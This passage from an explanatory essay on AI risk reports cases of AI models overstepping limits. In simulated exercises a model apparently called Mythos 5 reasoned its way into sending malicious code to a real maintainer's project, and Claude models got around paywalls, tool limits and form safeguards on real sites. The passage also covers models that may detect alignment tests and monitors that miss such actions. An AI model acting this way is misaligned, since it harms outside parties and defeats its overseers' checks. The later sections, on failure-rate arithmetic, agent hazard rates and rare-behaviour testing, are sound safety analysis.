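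When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. One was that the exercise must be solvable, so the only route it had found must be part of the exercise. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers identified supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive was finishing the task, though they had too little information about the model's training to be sure.

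This is the kind of case that Yudkowsky's correction describes. The model was looking for a way to finish its task and found one that went through a real person's project. No attacker supplied a malicious input, and there is no sign that the model wanted to hurt the maintainer. Chance doesn't explain its behaviour well, because random errors would not all have favoured carrying on. The episode also weakens Pope's claim that security reasoning can wait until a hostile AI exists, since a model that was only determined to finish its task did some of what a hostile one would do. Mythos 5 is still far from the AI that Yudkowsky fears, because it was not trying to escape control or defeat its makers, and a plain order usually stopped it.

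Newer Claude models did better. In the replay, Opus 5.5 was the only model in the main comparison that never attacked. In a wider set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. If the improvement is real, developers can find this kind of fault and largely remove it within months, as Pope and the advocates of ordinary engineering would expect.

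The improvement in the newer Claude models may be partly or entirely illusory. They suspected much more often that they were taking an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they had better values or were better at spotting the test. By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more attacks from OpenAI's newest model than from its predecessors. In the wider exercises, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. This comparison is also weakened because GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

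The models' reasons for stopping may be more informative than the rates. When Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's perfect score is therefore weak evidence of good values, because a more capable model with the same values might have got past the obstacles.

### Unintended actions on real websites

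Anthropic's other, milder cases came from its own evaluations and everyday internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than its earlier security incidents.

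These cases support different sides of the dispute. Getting around a paywall or a limit on a tool looks like the result of a search, since the model met an obstacle and found another way. Submitting a form by mistake could be carelessness, which Stapp's rule already covers. Under that rule, if a system can send the form, someone or something will eventually send it at the wrong time. Anthropic has not published enough detail to show which cases were which.

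Ordinary precautions would have prevented much of this. A model with no internet connection can't submit code to a stranger's project, and AISI has since tightened the security and monitoring of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the July incident and three earlier ones on failures of operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite the security failures in support of their view.

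Monitoring is less certain to help. Järviniemi and colleagues recount one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, in which the company concluded that its automated monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's mistaken reasoning made the actions look legitimate. The monitor and the model's own judgement would have failed together for the same reason, as Coral expected the seven hidden keys to do.

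## How a small chance of failure grows, and Yampolskiy's claim that AI will fail

Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety and computer security at the University of Louisville, argues that an AI system will fail given enough time, even if nobody attacks it. He set out the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), whose second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, appears to be a joke. The paper lists sixteen failures of AI systems, from a 1959 program called the General Problem Solver, which couldn't solve real-world problems, to a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter in 2016. Yampolskiy generalizes from these failures that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X."

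It also proposes a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system will eventually fail, and that anyone whose system hasn't failed should "just wait longer". Yampolskiy (2018) repeated the theorem in the journal version, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*. He argued that people can change their passwords and carry on after an ordinary security failure, but a single failure with a superintelligence could kill everyone, so there would be only one chance to get it right.

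On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as perpetual motion. He said its makers would have to write the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, and it would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more. He used the phrase again in September 2026 on the podcast The Great Simplification. When the host asked about his estimate that AI has a 99% chance of causing human extinction, Yampolskiy replied that the number just represents the impossibility of control, and that the nines don't correspond to measured properties of any model.

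Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy. Yampolskiy has no comparable law that rules out safe AI. He has argued at length that people can't fully predict, explain or verify an advanced AI, but an AI may be safe even if nobody can prove it.

His view of the remedy has changed more than his argument. In 2016 he saw no conceivable way to enforce a ban on general AI, and thought forcing such limits on people was "neither practical nor desirable". In 2024 he favoured a pause until developers could show certain safety capabilities, which would become a permanent ban if those capabilities proved impossible. By September 2026 he said that "A pause is not enough" and called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with narrow tools still allowed. A ban is also a safeguard that people would have to maintain forever, so by his own theorem it would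 eventually fail, though it could delay superintelligence for a long time first.

### What the list of failures supports

A list of failures can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out all the times the systems worked. Yampolskiy saw an exponential trend in his list, and ten of the sixteen entries come from 2015 and 2016. But by then, far more AI systems were in use and far more reporters were watching them.

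The 2016 paper also lists failures of older safeguards, including picked locks, forged signatures and escapes from maximum-security prisons. These examples show that locks can be picked, but not that every lock will be, since many are discarded without anyone having tried to pick them.

Some AI systems are exceptions too. The same paper mentions that computers learned to play a perfect game of checkers in 2007. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) accepted that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program line by line, and called such a program "fully controllable, explainable and safe". Two years later he told Fridman that a tic-tac-toe AI will fail by losing games it should draw. Both remarks can be true if the second is about badly written programs, since a verified program would lose only if its hardware failed.

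Yudkowsky, who is himself pessimistic about AI, had already objected to claims of this kind, and Yampolskiy quotes him at length. He argued that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. He thought it more likely that the problem could be solved but that nobody would solve it in time. Yampolskiy agreed that the problem deserved detailed study before anyone gave up on it. He then limited his own claim to the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. No such system exists, so the list of past failures doesn't include one.

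### The arithmetic of repeated risk

The prediction that a system will eventually fail has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the system has the same hazard, p, in every period, where the hazard is the chance that it fails in that period if it hasn't failed already. It survives one period with probability 1 − p and n periods with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure in n periods is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

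A system with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing at least once within a century. If the chance is one in a billion per action, the system has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a billion actions and a 99.995% chance in ten billion.

Yampolskiy used this reasoning when he and Fridman discussed mathematical proofs of safety. He said that more resources might bring such proofs to 99.9% or closer to 100%, but never all the way, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would still run into a problem. Such a system would make about 3 × 10^18 decisions, so to keep the total risk of failure below 1%, the chance of failure per decision would have to be less than about 3 × 10^-21.

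The long-run risk depends on what the missing 0.1% means. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a system that makes a billion decisions a second makes about a million mistakes a second. But if there is a 0.1% chance that the proof of the whole design contains an error, the risk from that error never exceeds 0.1%, however long the system runs. Yampolskiy didn't say which he meant. He could reply that even a correct program runs on hardware that can break, so there is some new risk of failure in every period.

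The formula also assumes that the hazard never changes. If it does change, the chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each period. That product shrinks to zero only if the hazards, added together, grow without limit (or if failure is certain in some period). Four cases show how much this matters:

| Hazard in each period | Risk after 100 periods | Risk after a million periods | Risk in the limit |
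|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each period | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% divided by the number of the period | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| An even chance of no hazard at all, otherwise always 1% | 32% | 50% | 50% |

If the hazard starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each period, the hazards add up to only 10%, so most such systems never fail. If the hazard is 1%/n in period n, failure is certain in the limit, but it becomes more likely than not only after about 7 × 10^29 periods. With one-second periods, that is more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

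If there is a 50% chance that a system has no hazard, a century without failure raises that chance to 73%. The system itself hasn't changed, but people have learned about it. Each year without failure is some evidence that the failure isn't coming, so "just wait longer" is bad advice about such a system.

Yampolskiy has a reason to think the hazard of a superintelligence would not fade. The system would keep learning, rewriting its own code and meeting malicious people, so its good record would partly reflect an earlier version. This is a better argument than the list of failures, but it concerns what the hazards will be. The formula takes those as inputs, so it can't be used to establish them.

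### Failure and catastrophe

Fridman's main objection was that it is "a big leap" from getting a system to do something unintended to getting it to destroy civilization. Yampolskiy answered that today's systems do limited damage when they fail because they aren't capable of more. He said that if people build systems that can affect all of humanity, "the damage is proportionate".

A system's capability limits how much damage a failure can do, but most failures do far less. An airliner can kill everyone on board, yet most of its faults only delay a flight. The risk of catastrophe is the hazard multiplied by the share of failures that are catastrophic. Suppose a system fails once in a billion actions and one failure in a million is a catastrophe. After ten billion actions, some failure is almost certain, but the chance of a catastrophe is only about one in 100,000. At a billion actions a second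 for a century, catastrophe would also be practically certain. Fridman's distinction can therefore make an enormous difference to the risk, but it doesn't remove it.

Yampolskiy could say that only loss of control matters, since the 2016 paper treats control of a superintelligence as all or nothing. The relevant number would then be how many chances the system has to escape control. Misspelled words and lost board games would be weak evidence, because they are failures of a different kind.

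The two men also disagreed about whether small accidents would make large ones less likely. Fridman expected a dramatic but survivable accident to alarm people and bring regulation. Yampolskiy thought such accidents work like vaccines, because people see that everyone is still here, conclude that the danger was exaggerated and carry on. If Fridman is right, the hazard should fall as failures accumulate. Yampolskiy's argument is a reason it might not, though his example in the interview was hypothetical.

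### Whether AI agents have a constant hazard

Researchers have tried to measure how the hazard varies in AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The research organization METR gave agents 170 tasks, mainly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and rated each task by how long it takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant hazard for each minute a task takes a person fit the results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve.

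With a constant hazard, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. An agent should reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% rate on 15-minute tasks, which are about a quarter as long. With a constant hazard, it would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

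Ord called these results suggestive and asked for a formal statistical test. He changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted a new analysis of the same kind of data. In that analysis the hazard appeared to fall for every model, and faster for people than for AI. He also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well gave estimates differing by a factor of twenty for the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time.

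This conclusion may also be premature. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves like these can't establish that the hazard falls during a task. Some tasks are easier than others of the same length, and successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The average hazard then appears to fall even if it is constant within every task.

Repeated runs of the same task help to separate these explanations because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. If every task of a given length has an even chance of success, two runs will both succeed a quarter of the time, but if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both will succeed half the time. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that hazards fall within a task. For the five most capable models in the older data, the results counted against a constant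 or falling hazard. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task is like a short one continued, which can't be confirmed from the data.

Hazards have clearly fallen from one model to the next. METR found that the length of task the best models could complete half the time was doubling every seven months, and Ord noted that a hazard that halves every seven months would produce this trend. That is a fall of about 9% a month, close to the case in which the hazard falls by a tenth each period and total risk levels off. But people also give better models longer tasks and use them more often, which raises the total risk. Failing a programming task is also very different from causing a catastrophe.

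### A million steps without an error

Engineers can also reduce the hazard by checking each step. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Language models can usually explain the method but make mistakes in long solutions. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes tests in which models had an explicit rule for every move. Their failures were better explained by an accumulation of small random errors than by a breakdown in reasoning.

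Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of one in a thousand per move, the chance of a perfect solution would be less than one in 10^455. The team solved it without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model.

They called the model separately for each move, giving it the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asking for the next move and the resulting position. For each move, they kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. They threw away any answer that was too long or wrongly formatted, because either was a sign that the model had become confused.

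Suppose each call has a chance e of being wrong and, in the worst case, all the wrong calls give the same answer. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the wrong one wins with probability e^k / (e^k + (1 − e)^k). With e at one in a thousand and k at three, that is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error over a million moves is about 0.1%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about a thousand times rarer, so a lead of four would keep the chance at about 0.1% over a billion moves. In this setting, reliability grows much faster than the number of calls needed.

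The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If one position misleads the model 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins 77% of votes with a required lead of three and 98% with a lead of ten. More voting makes the result worse, and one such position in a million would spoil the solution. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and found none that it got wrong both times. But in the full run, one move took 18 rounds of voting. When they accepted long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain.

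The puzzle was also an easy case, because the researchers supplied the strategy and nobody was trying to make the model fail. Under optimization pressure, the voting copies' errors can stop being independent. For example, if an attacker finds an input that fools one copy of the model, it will probably fool the other copies too.

### Testing for failures that are too rare to see

With voting or any other safety method, someone has to check that the remaining hazard is small enough. Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. The largest hazard consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or about 3/n. A thousand clean trials show only that the hazard is below about 0.3%, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion. Testers would need about 300 times as many clean trials as there will be uses to establish that a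 system has less than a 1% chance of failing during its whole period of use.

Developers test far less than this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for a way to get more information from each test. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have had a small chance of complying, and researchers can estimate that chance by repeating the request or by examining the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The chance of at least one failure over n queries is then 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn), which is the compounding formula with a different hazard for each query.

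The overall risk depends heavily on the few most dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues took the ten highest scores in a test set, fitted a line to them and extended it to predict how bad the worst query would be in a much larger set. They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. They also found that the combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

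This method makes much better use of a test than counting failures does, but it relies on the pattern among the worst test queries continuing at larger scales. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about a thousandfold increase, and going from a thousand test queries to a billion queries a day is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that the queries in use would resemble those in the test. They did not study users who adapt their requests to the model's answers. Such users would break this assumption, and so would a model that behaves better when a query looks like a test.
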